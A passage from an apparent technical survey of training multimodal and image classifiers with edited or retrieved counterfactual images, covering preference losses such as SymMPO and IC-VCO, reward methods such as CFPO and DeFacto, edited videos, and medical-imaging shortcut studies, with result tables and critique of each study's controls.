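Counts and relations were also the main problem in VisMin two years earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that image generators, like the models being tested, are biased towards familiar arrangements. If so, edits are least reliable for unusual images, which would be the most useful.

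If an automatically generated dataset had equal numbers of these five edits and no checks, about 39% of its images would be unacceptable. With only counts and relations, more than 60% would be. These figures include images the researchers rejected for blur, ambiguity or visible editing boundaries, so they are not rates of failed edits, and some of the rejected images might do no harm in training. Still, a single error rate for a mixed dataset is a poor guide to the error rate for any one type of edit. Human checking is most useful for counts, relations and directions.

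Replacing the human checkers with a model is risky for the same edits. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 32B answered only 4.2% of the accepted leg-counting edits correctly. As a filter, it would keep about 5 of the 110 good images, and a similar model would have the least to learn from those. With 16 examples in the prompt, it would keep about 39, and Gemma-4 31B would keep about 77. A few verified examples could therefore make automatic filters much better.

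The rates also show that CF-VLM takes a risk by training on the edited image that best fits the old caption. If each edit had Gemini's acceptance rate and errors were independent, 38% of groups of four colour edits would include at least one unacceptable image, as would 98% of groups of four counting edits. CF-VLM's error rates may well be higher because it used SDXL, an older generator.

### Retrieving real images instead of generating them

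Earlier in 2026, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid generation errors by searching for real photographs. In their method, CIRCLES, a multimodal language model lists the image attributes that matter most for the question. For each attribute, it writes a caption that describes the image with only that attribute changed. CLIP then finds the labelled images that best fit the caption and have a similar question. The prompt contains 16 of these and the 16 images most similar to the original.

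For example, the photographs most similar to one of a Magnolia Warbler were mostly of Myrtle Warblers, and the model answered "Myrtle Warbler". CIRCLES also searched for photographs of similar birds without the black head markings. When the prompt included those photographs and their species names, the model answered correctly.

The table shows Gemma3-4B's accuracy in percent. OK-VQA consists of questions that require outside knowledge, and VizWiz of questions from blind people about their own photographs.

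| Examples in the prompt | Birds | Flowers | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 39.9 |
| Similar images | 65.4 | 86.7 | 26.7 | 56.1 |
| Similar images and a written list of attributes | 72.0 | 92.9 | 26.2 | 53.8 |
| Retrieved counterfactuals | 25.2 | 60.2 | 29.8 | 54.1 |
| Similar images and retrieved counterfactuals | 72.0 | 93.3 | 31.3 | 57.6 |

On birds and flowers, a written list of attributes helped about as much as the retrieved counterfactuals. On OK-VQA, most of the gain came from matching the questions, which the search for similar images did not do. Without question matching, CIRCLES scored 27.7% with one model, only a point above similar images alone, and it did worse than similar images with the other three models in the main comparison. The evidence for the counterfactuals is better on VizWiz, where CIRCLES without question matching beat similar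 images by 0.4 to 3.5 points with all four models.

The advantage was generally smaller with larger models. On birds, it was 6.6 points for Gemma3-4B and 0.7 for Gemma3-12B. The advantage grew when fewer labelled images were available. After Xiong and colleagues randomly removed 75% of the labelled images, Gemma3-4B's relative improvement on birds rose from 10% to 16%.

Errors do less harm with retrieval than with editing, because a retrieved photograph keeps its original label. In one failed case, the model chose "nest nearby" as the key attribute of a bird, which does not help identify the species. The retrieved examples were useless, but their labels were still right, whereas a failed edit puts a wrong answer in the prompt. Real photographs also have no editing artefacts.

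The disadvantage of retrieval is that two photographs differ in many ways, so the model gets less information about which difference changed the answer. Retrieval also depends on what the collection contains. It can find a warbler without head markings, but probably not a peacock with three legs. Xiong and colleagues did not compare their retrieved images with generated ones. Retrieval seems better suited to attributes that vary naturally, and generation to combinations missing from the collection. However, those combinations include the counts and arrangements that generators most often get wrong.

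## Edited images in preference and reinforcement learning

A multimodal language model hallucinates when its answer contains something the image does not support, such as a dog in a description of an empty street. Language bias is one cause, and having the model write out its reasoning first does not fix it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Through the Chain* that two reasoning models hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the non-reasoning model they derive from, and attended less to the image.

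Supervised fine-tuning gives a model correct answers to imitate but no wrong ones to avoid. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning can penalize wrong answers directly, and edited images help expose them. If a model answers "yellow" for a photograph of yellow bananas and gives the same answer after the bananas are edited to be green, the second answer is wrong, even if it sounds plausible.

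### A preference loss for two images

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely.

The usual form of preference optimization, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), calculates the reward from the model's own probabilities. For an answer y to a question about image m, the reward is

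r(m, y) = β log [π(y|m) / π_ref(y|m)] + β log Z(m),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training and β is a constant. Z(m) is a sum over all possible answers, which is too large to compute. If y is better than y′, the loss is −log σ(r(m, y) − r(m, y′)), where σ is the logistic function. Both rewards contain the same Z(m), so it cancels.

Now let y be the right answer for m, and y′ the right answer for a second image, m′. The loss for the image pair is

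L_pair = −log σ(r(m, y) − r(m, y′)) − log σ(r(m′, y′) − r(m′, y)).

Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so the loss is 2 log 2, or 1.39. If the model learns to favour "yellow" by 2 whatever the image shows, the loss rises to 2.25. If it favours "yellow" by 2 when the bananas are yellow and "green" by 2 when they are green, the loss falls to 0.25.

### Symmetric multimodal preference optimization

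This loss is the core of SymMPO, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, proposed as a replacement for one-sided losses. A one-sided loss, as in the earlier method mDPO, compares the same answer across two images:

L_one-sided = −log σ(β log [π(y|m) / π_ref(y|m)] − β log [π(y|m′) / π_ref(y|m′)]).

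Here m′ is typically a cropped or noisy copy of m. Since the images differ, Z(m) and Z(m′) do not cancel, but the formula omits the resulting term, c = β log Z(m) − β log Z(m′). This term should affect how strongly the model learns from each pair. At the start of training, the one-sided loss gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The correct weight would be 0.12 if c were 2, and 0.88 if c were −2.

A one-sided loss also doesn't specify the right answer for m′. The model can reduce the loss by detecting the edit and making y less likely whenever an image looks cropped or noisy.

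For the main version of SymMPO, Liu and colleagues used CLIP to match each of about 21,400 images with the most similar other image in the dataset, rather than editing images. A multimodal model wrote a detailed caption for each image, and a language model used the caption to sort the claims in sampled answers into supported and unsupported ones. The language model wrote the preferred answer from the supported claims and, for the ordinary DPO that SymMPO also includes, a rejected answer from the unsupported ones. Two further loss terms keep the preferred answers likely and make the preference about equally strong for both images.

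The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. All three methods used the same training settings.

| Test | Untrained | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 41.7 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations | 56.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| Object-HalBench, descriptions with hallucinations | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
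| MMStar, general ability | 33.3 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 |

SymMPO beat mDPO on all five tests without losing general ability. Plain DPO did better than SymMPO on Object-HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because their automatic captions missed fine details. When they removed only the image-pair loss, accuracy on AMBER fell by 0.9 points and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose to 50.0%. MMHal-Bench has 96 images, so that rise amounts to seven answers.

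Because both images come from the same collection, the model has no editing trace to detect. But the two images differ in many ways, as with SimpleAug. In one training pair, one photograph shows three people at a dinner table and the other shows four, and the chairs and bottles also differ.

Liu and colleagues also tried other contrasting images. Similar photographs, noisy copies and newly generated images all worked better than black images or random crops. Noise hides details but does not change what the scene contains, so some of the benefit may not require a real difference in content.

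### Edited images in place of generated ones

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested edited images in the same kind of training. They argue that retrieved or newly generated images differ so much in style and background that a model can tell them apart without checking the relevant detail.

Their program often starts from a hallucination, a detail in the rejected answer that is not in the photograph. An image editor adds that detail, which makes the claim true of the edited image. A multimodal model plans the edit, changes the matching words in the correct answer, and checks the result. The program produced 19,453 examples from about 21,400 originals, a 91% success rate according to the automatic check.

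Deng and colleagues also introduced a new method, IC-VCO, which gives the model both images at once and tells it which one to answer about. The two answers then share the same input, so Z cancels. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks, in percent, with generated and edited contrasting images:

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | Edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | Edited |
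|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO (simplified) | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Without preference training, the two models scored 59.14% and 62.46%. Edited images improved every method, but by at most about one point. The gains may not all come from the images, since the edited set also has more closely matched answers. DPO does not contrast images, yet it gained 1.1 points with LLaVA-OneVision.

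The table also provides little evidence that the missing Z terms matter much in practice. The one-sided mDPO scored within 0.2 points of SymMPO in all four columns, although this SymMPO lacked one of its usual loss terms. In a more direct test, Deng and colleagues found that a one-sided image loss scored 1.97 points lower than DPO on generated images and 0.56 lower on edited ones. However, the two losses differ in what they compare as well as in whether Z cancels. One-sided losses are still used, for example in *Learning More from Less* (2026), which trains models on edited charts.

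A model could in principle succeed here by detecting the edit and matching rewritten answers to edited images, as CLIP could with machine-written captions and generated images. Deng and colleagues found that models ranked the answers correctly less often during training with edited images than with generated ones. The edits are therefore harder to exploit, but this does not rule out the shortcut. Passing the original images through the editor with a null edit would be a better test.

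IC-VCO raised LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score on BLINK, a benchmark of general visual perception, from 45.1% to 49.4%. But the same model's accuracy on relations in AMBER fell from 74.5% to 70.5%. Deng and colleagues suggest this is partly because only 828 of the edits change a relation. Joshi and He saw a similar pattern in text.

### Counterfactual Policy Optimization

Most recent reinforcement learning for multimodal models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer receives a reward R. An answer's advantage is (R − mean)/(standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a correct guess from the question's wording receives the same reward as a correct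 answer based on the image.

In *CFPO*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for answers that depend on the image. Their method, Counterfactual Policy Optimization, intervenes in the model's attention layers instead of editing pixels. It finds the links between question words and image positions that have attention scores more than two standard deviations above the mean, then replaces the image content in those links with the average over all image positions.

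Let ρ be the probability of an answer in normal processing divided by its probability after this replacement. The bonus is

γ(ρ − log ρ − 1),

where γ is a small constant. The expression in brackets is 0 if the replacement makes no difference and 0.31 if the answer was twice as probable before it. It is also positive, at 0.19, if the answer was half as probable before it. The bonus therefore encourages any dependence on the selected details, including one that misleads the model. Only the ordinary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, favours correctness.

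The closest comparison between random and targeted edits is with PAPO, an earlier method that adds a similar bonus but masks random parts of the input image. The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Added to GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.88% |
| Random masks on the image (PAPO) | 54.59% |
| Strongest links, replaced by the image average (CFPO) | 55.30% |
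| Strongest links, with noise added | 55.01% |
| Strongest links, replaced by the average of the text | 53.87% |
| More links (threshold of one standard deviation) | 54.62% |
| Fewer links (threshold of three standard deviations) | 54.38% |

PAPO's random masks gave half of CFPO's gain. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, they gave a little more than half. Accuracy rose from 55.60% to 57.24% with PAPO and to 58.49% with CFPO. The remaining difference may not be due to targeting, because PAPO edits pixels and CFPO edits internal representations. Yu and colleagues did not try replacing an equal number of randomly chosen links, which would have separated the two explanations.

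The choice of replacement mattered more than the difference between PAPO and CFPO. Text averages do not belong at an image position, and using them there removed the whole gain. A disruptive edit is apparently not enough to teach the model to use the image.

A model could earn CFPO's bonus by detecting edits, changing its output whenever it encounters averaged content, which never occurs in normal use. No experiment tested whether this happens. The ordinary reward limits the damage, but only if the bonus is small. With DAPO, which has no penalty for drifting from the original model, doubling γ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered accuracy from 57.38% to 56.37%, and the reward for correct answers fell late in training. Reaching 58.49% accuracy required an extra term to stabilize the model's outputs.

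At its best settings, CFPO improved on GRPO and DAPO on all ten benchmarks, so there is no sign of a loss in ordinary accuracy. Each training step took 54% longer than with GRPO. Yu and colleagues report a larger gain with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, which averaged 55.9% with CFPO and 49.3% with PAPO. They took the PAPO result from the original PAPO paper, so differences between the two training runs may have contributed to the gain.

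### DeFacto: rewarding "Unknown"

*DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) makes two edited versions of the input image. For a question such as "What does his shirt say?", a multimodal model lists the things to look for, such as the man and his shirt, and a detector finds them. One version hides the relevant regions, so the model should answer "Unknown", and the other hides irrelevant regions, so the original answer still applies.

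The second version prevents the model from simply answering "Unknown" whenever it detects a mask. The model could still rely on the size or number of masks if these differ between relevant and irrelevant regions.

The model must give the coordinates of the regions it used, its reasoning and an answer. The reward has three parts:

| Part | Original image or irrelevant regions hidden | Relevant regions hidden |
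|---|---|---|
| Answer | Reward for the correct answer, penalty for "Unknown" | Reward for "Unknown", penalty for any other answer, extra penalty for the original answer |
| Regions | Reward for overlap with relevant regions, penalty for overlap with irrelevant ones | None |
| Format | Reward for the required format | The same |

The extra penalty makes failed edits harmful. If the detector misses the shirt, the writing stays visible, and a model that reads it correctly gets the lowest score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors make occasional errors but did not measure how these errors affect training.

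The next table shows percent accuracy as parts of the method are added. VSR tests spatial relations, and DocVQA and TextVQA require reading text.

| Training | VQA v2 | OK-VQA | ScienceQA | VSR | DocVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 67.0 | 58.9 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 79.1 |
| Fine-tuning on original images | 61.2 | 42.0 | 82.7 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning with both kinds of masked image | 66.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 73.0 |
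| Reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and format | 70.4 | 56.9 | 85.9 | 58.4 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| Full DeFacto | 72.1 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 82.9 |

Fine-tuning on the original images made the model much worse, and adding masked images recovered most of the loss, including 32 points on DocVQA. The model still scored lower than it had before fine-tuning on five of the six tests. Only the full method improved on the pre-fine-tuning scores on all six, and its last step lowered accuracy on ScienceQA by 2.3 points.

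These ablations add random and targeted masks in the same step, so they do not compare the two. The last step also adds both the reward for "Unknown" and the reward for choosing the right regions, so the large gain on VSR could come from either.

There is better evidence that DeFacto does not simply detect masks. When Xu and colleagues hid regions that people had marked as relevant, the model answered "Unknown" 64.1% of the time. When they replaced the whole image with a different one, which left no mask to detect, it did so 61.4% of the time. The better of two comparison models answered "Unknown" about 46% of the time in both tests. DeFacto still gave an unsupported answer in more than a third of cases. The main experiments do not measure how often it wrongly answers "Unknown" when a mask covers something irrelevant.

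### Declining to outline an object that is gone

A model can also hallucinate by marking an object that is not there. In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) studied models that outline whatever a description refers to. They used GPT-4o to replace one object in a photograph with a similar one, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi, and checked the results by hand. If a model is asked to outline the blue bus in the edited image, it should decline instead of outlining the taxi.

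Their model, RobustSeg, learns from all four combinations of image and description by supervised fine-tuning, without preferences or a reward. It must outline the bus in the original image and the taxi in the edited one, and decline in the other two cases. Since each image has one description that fits and one that doesn't, the model can't decide when to decline just by detecting the edit. It could still decide correctly by matching machine-written descriptions to edited images.

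Li and colleagues measured how severe a hallucination is by the area a model wrongly outlines. A score of 0 means it outlined nothing, and 1 means it outlined exactly the other object. SESAME is an earlier model that learned to reject false descriptions of ordinary photographs.

| Image and description | LISA-7B | SESAME | RobustSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, new object described directly | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
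| Edited image, old object described directly | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Original image, new object described by its use or other clues | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Edited image, old object described by its use or other clues | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

RobustSeg had the lowest scores, but its improvement over SESAME was much smaller on edited images than on originals. If it had merely learned to recognize GPT-4o's edits, one would expect a larger improvement on the edited images. It also did better than SESAME on unedited photographs from another benchmark, FP-RefCOCO, correctly judging whether the object was present in 83.4% of cases, compared with SESAME's 79.8%. The accuracy of its outlines rose by 1.6 points there, so learning to decline did not make it worse at outlining.

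It is unclear how much the edited images contributed, because Li and colleagues did not train the same model without them. The edited images made up only about 6% of the samples in the training mixture, which also included false descriptions from FP-RefCOCO.

### Edited videos

Video models have a similar bias towards ordinary events. If an object vanishes partway through a clip, a model may describe what usually happens instead. *Taming Hallucinations* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes such clips by editing real videos with a program that distorts the picture, removes or replaces an object, or makes something physically impossible happen. Several multimodal models vote on whether the more complex edits succeeded.

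Models that overlook strange events are also bad at writing questions about them. The program therefore gives the question writer a description of the edit. For reinforcement learning, it produced 20,000 pairs of original and edited videos, each pair with a question whose answer differs between the two.

The model is rewarded for a correct answer in the required format. In GRPO-style training, the total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. If a model is right 90% of the time on real videos and 50% on edited ones, this value is 0.6 for the real videos and 1.0 for the edited ones, so the model learns more from the edited videos. Huang and colleagues rescale both values to their average, 0.8.

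They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 104,000 questions, then applied reinforcement learning. On 600 test pairs, the share with both answers correct rose from 52.8% to 58.7% after fine-tuning and 76.8% after reinforcement learning. Without the rescaling, the share reached 74.8%. Accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.1% on the edited videos and from 91.7% to 95.8% on the real ones.

A further experiment compared types of training data:

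| Training videos | Both answers correct | Average change on four general video tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | – |
| Real only | 29.0% | −2.1 points |
| Edited only | 13.1% | +1.7 points |
| Real and edited pairs | 70.6% | +1.8 points |

A model trained only on edited videos probably learns to expect something strange in every clip, and one trained only on real videos learns to expect nothing strange. A model trained on pairs of real and edited videos has to tell the two apart, but it could do so by detecting traces left by the video editor, which are also present in the test pairs. Huang and colleagues did not run the real videos through the editor to check for this.

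The full method also improved results on all four general tests, by 1.2 to 5.8 points, and on EventHallusion, a separate hallucination test, from 33.5% to 61.3%. These gains are harder to explain by the model recognizing traces left by the editor. Larger models improved less on the test pairs. The 72-billion-parameter version rose from 58.9% to 69.4%, but it had only 20 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 600 for the smallest model.

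*CounterVid* (2026) generates videos of alternative actions instead of impossible events. A multimodal model looks at a frame from a real video and proposes other actions that the people or objects in it could perform. A further check discards proposals that involve absent objects or are too similar to one another. Since the alternatives are all plausible, a model cannot find the right answer just by noticing a strange event, though it may still detect that a video is generated.

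## Experiments that vary the quality of the generator

The clearest way to test whether better edits train better models is to change the generator and keep the rest of the training the same. The most direct experiments of this kind use image-only models, mostly with medical scans. Experiments on multimodal models only partly match this design, such as the RePair study's comparison of two image editors.

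How well the image-only results apply to multimodal models depends on the kind of edit. The medical studies use label-preserving edits, which teach a model to ignore features such as the make of the scanner. CLIP's image encoder could learn from such edits similarly. When a label-changing edit fails, however, the example also gets a wrong answer or caption, so multimodal models may tolerate fewer such failures. The image-only experiments also provide no evidence about language bias, because they include no questions for a model to exploit. Unlike the make of a scanner, which is irrelevant to every diagnosis, an object in visual question answering can matter for one question and not for another.

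### Training on mammograms from different scanners

Mammograms look different depending on the scanner, and models often do worse on scanners that were rare in their training data. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model ignore the scanner. They used a large American dataset in which 90% of the images come from one type of scanner and the rest from five others. They excluded images from one of those five from training.

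Their generator changes which scanner an image appears to come from. It summarizes the image x as a code z, then predicts how the image would look, μ(z, c), given the code and a scanner c. To change the scanner from c to c′, it adds the difference between two predictions to the original:

x′ = x + μ(z, c′) − μ(z, c).

Details that the generator cannot predict therefore stay in the image.

The training method builds on SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no captions or labels. SimCLR makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image and trains an encoder to give them similar vectors, while pushing apart the vectors of different images. Roschewitz and colleagues instead paired each mammogram with its counterfactual for a randomly chosen scanner, then cropped and recoloured both. The two images share the breast but not the scanner, so the encoder can match them only by using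 features of the breast.

To test the encoder, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output to predict breast density, using varying numbers of labelled mammograms. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

### Three generators

Roschewitz and colleagues compared three versions of the generator. The first was trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and the second for twenty. The third was trained for twenty epochs and then fine-tuned using a classifier that checked whether the edited images matched the intended scanner. In this table, effectiveness is the share of edited images that a scanner classifier trained on real images assigned to the intended scanner. The other two columns give the error after a null edit and after editing an image and then editing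 it back.

| Generator | Effectiveness | Null edit | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 49% | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| Twenty epochs | 77% | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.002 |
| Twenty epochs and fine-tuning | 96% | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.004 |

Roschewitz and colleagues report the encoders' results as differences in AUC from ordinary SimCLR. Even with the one-epoch generator, the encoder did as well as SimCLR or better. Greater effectiveness mainly helped on rare scanners. On the rarest, the Senographe Pristina, fine-tuning the generator raised AUC by a further 4, 2, 0.5 and 1.8 points, depending on the number of labelled mammograms. On another scanner, the Clearview CSM, effectiveness rose from 85% to 97% with almost no change in AUC. They conclude that effectiveness above 80% is good enough for their method.

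The result for the Pristina is less certain than it looks because the test set has only 101 images from this scanner. The result is an average over three training runs, but averaging over runs does not remove the uncertainty from such a small sample.

Unsurprisingly, the one-epoch generator did no harm. If an edit fails, the image still shows the same breast and still looks as if it came from the original scanner. The original and edited images then form an ordinary SimCLR pair, from which the encoder learns less than it would from a successful edit, but nothing false.

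Side effects could do much more damage here, because the encoder learns to ignore anything that differs within a pair. If the generator altered the tissue along with the scanner's style, the encoder would learn to ignore some of the tissue. Roschewitz and colleagues make this point, but all three of their generators preserved the rest of the image well, so the experiment tests the effect of failed edits, not side effects.

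It also shows that some quality measures can be useless for choosing a generator. Only effectiveness ranked the three generators correctly. The null-edit error is practically zero for all three because, when c′ equals c, the two predictions in the formula cancel and x′ equals x, however bad the generator is. The there-and-back error is lowest for the least effective generator, probably because that generator changes the images least.

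### Pairing the images or just adding them

The way training used the images also mattered, and much of the benefit came from pairing each counterfactual with its original. As a control, Roschewitz and colleagues added the same counterfactuals to SimCLR's training data without pairing them. This improved results for some scanners but not others, while pairing improved them more consistently. A classifier could identify the scanner from the encoder's output with 85% accuracy after ordinary SimCLR, 87% after adding unpaired counterfactuals and 68% after pairing.

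Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, found something similar with photographs of birds. They gave each bird four new backgrounds and trained an encoder to match versions of the same bird. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird type and background was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they used the new images only as extra training data. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since leaving out the matching also removed a stage of training. Yadav and colleagues describe the quality of the generated images as a limitation but did not vary it.

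### A shortcut between X-ray view and disease

The September 2026 study *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* tested edits against a shortcut that the researchers had deliberately created. The task was to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs). The shortcut was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from back to front (PA view), usually with the patient standing, or from front to back (AP view), often with the patient lying down.

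Their generator uses a flow model, which turns an encoded image into noise and back by following learned directions of change. Let E and D be the encoder and decoder, and let T_a turn noise into an encoded image of a patient with attributes a (view, age, sex and effusion). The edited image is

x′ = D(T_b(T_a⁻¹(E(x)))),

where b is the same as a except for the view. The noise carries the patient's individual anatomy from the original to the edited image. The researchers pretrained the generator on X-rays from one collection and adapted it to another.

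The shortcut was created by selecting training images so that effusions occurred mostly in PA views. Under the strongest bias, 81% of the PA images and 0.6% of the AP images showed an effusion. Under the weakest, the shares were 17.9% and 9.9%, so even that setting was not fully balanced.

They measured reliance on the shortcut by switching the view of each test image and counting how often the classifier's answer changed. With no treatment, this rate rose from 7% under the weakest bias to 59% under the strongest. As a control, they also made small edits without the generator by flipping, shifting and recolouring the images. The change rate for these edits stayed flat as the bias grew, so the classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any change. A null edit would have been a stricter control.

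They then compared three treatments, each with twice as much training data as the original set. Upsampling repeats images with rare combinations of view and effusion. Standard augmentation crops, rotates, recolours and partly erases images. Counterfactual augmentation adds each image with its view switched and its label unchanged. These are the results under the strongest bias:

| Training | Change rate | AUC, edited images | AUC, real images | AUC gap between views, real images |
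|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.593 | 0.531 | 0.703 | 0.084 |
| Upsampling | 0.468 | 0.581 | 0.734 | 0.030 |
| Standard augmentation | 0.655 | 0.528 | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.115 | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.071 |

Counterfactual augmentation was by far the best method on edited images, where it cut the change rate by four fifths. On real images, it was barely better than no treatment, and upsampling did slightly better by both measures. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they do not prove that upsampling is better. But there is no evidence that the large reduction in the change rate made the classifier more accurate on real X-rays.

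Although the paper describes its test sets as biased, the shortcut cannot have been nearly as useful on the real test images as it was in training. If the test images had the same bias as the training images, a classifier that used only the view would reach an AUC of 0.96. The untreated classifier relied heavily on the view and reached only 0.703. This matters because a shortcut that helped at test time would hide the benefit of unlearning it.

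Another possible explanation is that switching the view also disturbed the signs of an effusion. If an edit removes the effusion but the image keeps the label "effusion", the training example is mislabeled. According to an effusion classifier, 73% of images still had the right effusion status after a view edit, compared with 81% after a sex edit and 83% after an age edit. The classifier also makes mistakes on unedited images, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the differences suggest that view edits have more side effects.

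The classifier may also have learned to ignore only the generator's version of a view change. The main text says the training and test images came from the same generator, but the appendix describes a separate generator for each. Even separate generators could share mistakes, since they use the same method and similar data.

### Correcting a trained classifier

Counterfactual knowledge distillation starts with a classifier that already relies on a shortcut and uses edited images to correct it. Suppose the classifier should recognize blond hair, but 98% of its training images fit the pattern that blond people are women and others are men. The correction has four steps:

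1. A generator edits photographs until the classifier changes its answer.
2. An automatic check discards images that did not change the answer or look too unlike real ones.
3. A teacher discards images in which the hair colour changed and keeps those in which only the person's sex changed, with their original labels.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset.

The useful images are therefore the ones that fool the classifier. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) argues that the generator's speed and quality have limited this method. Most earlier generators search for each edit by repeatedly calculating gradients through a diffusion model. This is slow and can produce noise that changes the classifier's prediction without changing anything a person would notice.

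Their generator, DiDAE, edits the vector that a pretrained model such as CLIP produces for an image. In the extended version of this work, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, the edit is

z′ = z + (c′ − c)v,

where z is the vector, v is a direction that represents one concept, such as a person's sex, c is the image's present value along that direction, and c′ is the highest or lowest value found in real images. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image.

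The extended version measures success by "gain", the share of the classifier's error that the correction removes. The error is an average over all combinations of label and shortcut, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. If the error falls from 40% to 20%, the gain is 50%.

### Whether quality scores predict the gain

The extended paper remarks that automatic scores barely predicted how useful explanations were, citing *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). That study tested whether heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image a model used, help people classify everyday objects and dog breeds together with an AI system. Overall, the heatmaps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. On dog breeds, people using heatmaps with the AI did worse than the AI alone. The usual automatic scores for heatmaps correlated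 poorly with how well these teams performed. The study did not test counterfactual images or train models on them, so it has little bearing on whether quality scores predict training gains.

The extended paper's own results are more relevant. It compares six generators on three tasks: judging the brightness of a small square, where the shortcut is the background's brightness; recognizing blond hair, where it is the person's sex; and detecting tumours in tissue images, where it is the hospital. The flip rate is the share of images for which an edit changed the answers of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. Requiring both to change is meant to exclude meaningless noise. All figures are percentages.

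| Generator | Squares, flip rate | Gain | Hair, flip rate | Gain | Tumours, flip rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 12.5 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 38.8 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 66.3 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 34.6 | 15.3 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 69.1 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 49.5 | −3.9 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 23.4 | 43.0 | 22.2 |

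On the squares, the flip rate ranks the generators in the same order as the gain. On the real images, the agreement is weak, with rank correlations of 0.43 for hair and 0.37 for tumours. With only six generators, a correlation below about 0.89 is not statistically significant.

The size of the gain is even harder to predict. On the squares, DiME flipped only 8% of the images but removed 69% of the error. On tumours, it flipped about half of the images and made the classifier slightly worse. A few good edits are apparently enough for a simple task, but even many edits can be useless if they are the wrong kind.

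A high flip rate may not produce a large gain because it counts every edit that changes the answer, while the teacher discards edits that change the hair colour and keeps those that change only the person's sex. DAE flipped more than half of the faces but gained only 5%. It moves every image in a single direction, which tends to change hair colour, sex and make-up together. DiDAE, which can change one concept at a time, flipped far fewer faces than SCE but achieved a larger gain.

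A score for the variety of the edits partly supports this explanation. Its rank correlation with the gain was 0.77 for both squares and hair, but only 0.26 for tumours. The score may also favour DiDAE on hair, because the model that measures variety was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's directions.

The results also vary between versions of the work. In January 2026, Bender and Morik reported that FastDiME flipped 6.5% of the images of squares and had a gain of 8.8%. In the extended version, its flip rate is almost the same, at 6.9%, but its gain is 66.3%. DiDAE's flip rate rose from 17.5% to 81.9% between the versions, while its gain fell from 82.6% to 77.0%. The two versions define the flip rate somewhat differently, but changes this large suggest that the gain depends heavily on training details that the quality scores do not measure.

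Effectiveness scores also depend on the classifier used to measure them. In the chest X-ray study, the success rate for edits to effusions was 66% when measured with the main classifier, but 32% to 47% when the same edits were measured with six independent classifiers. For an older type of generator that had been trained against classifiers, the rate was 99% with the main classifier and 63% to 77% with the other six. The best mammogram generator was fine-tuned in a similar way, so its 96% score may also be too high.

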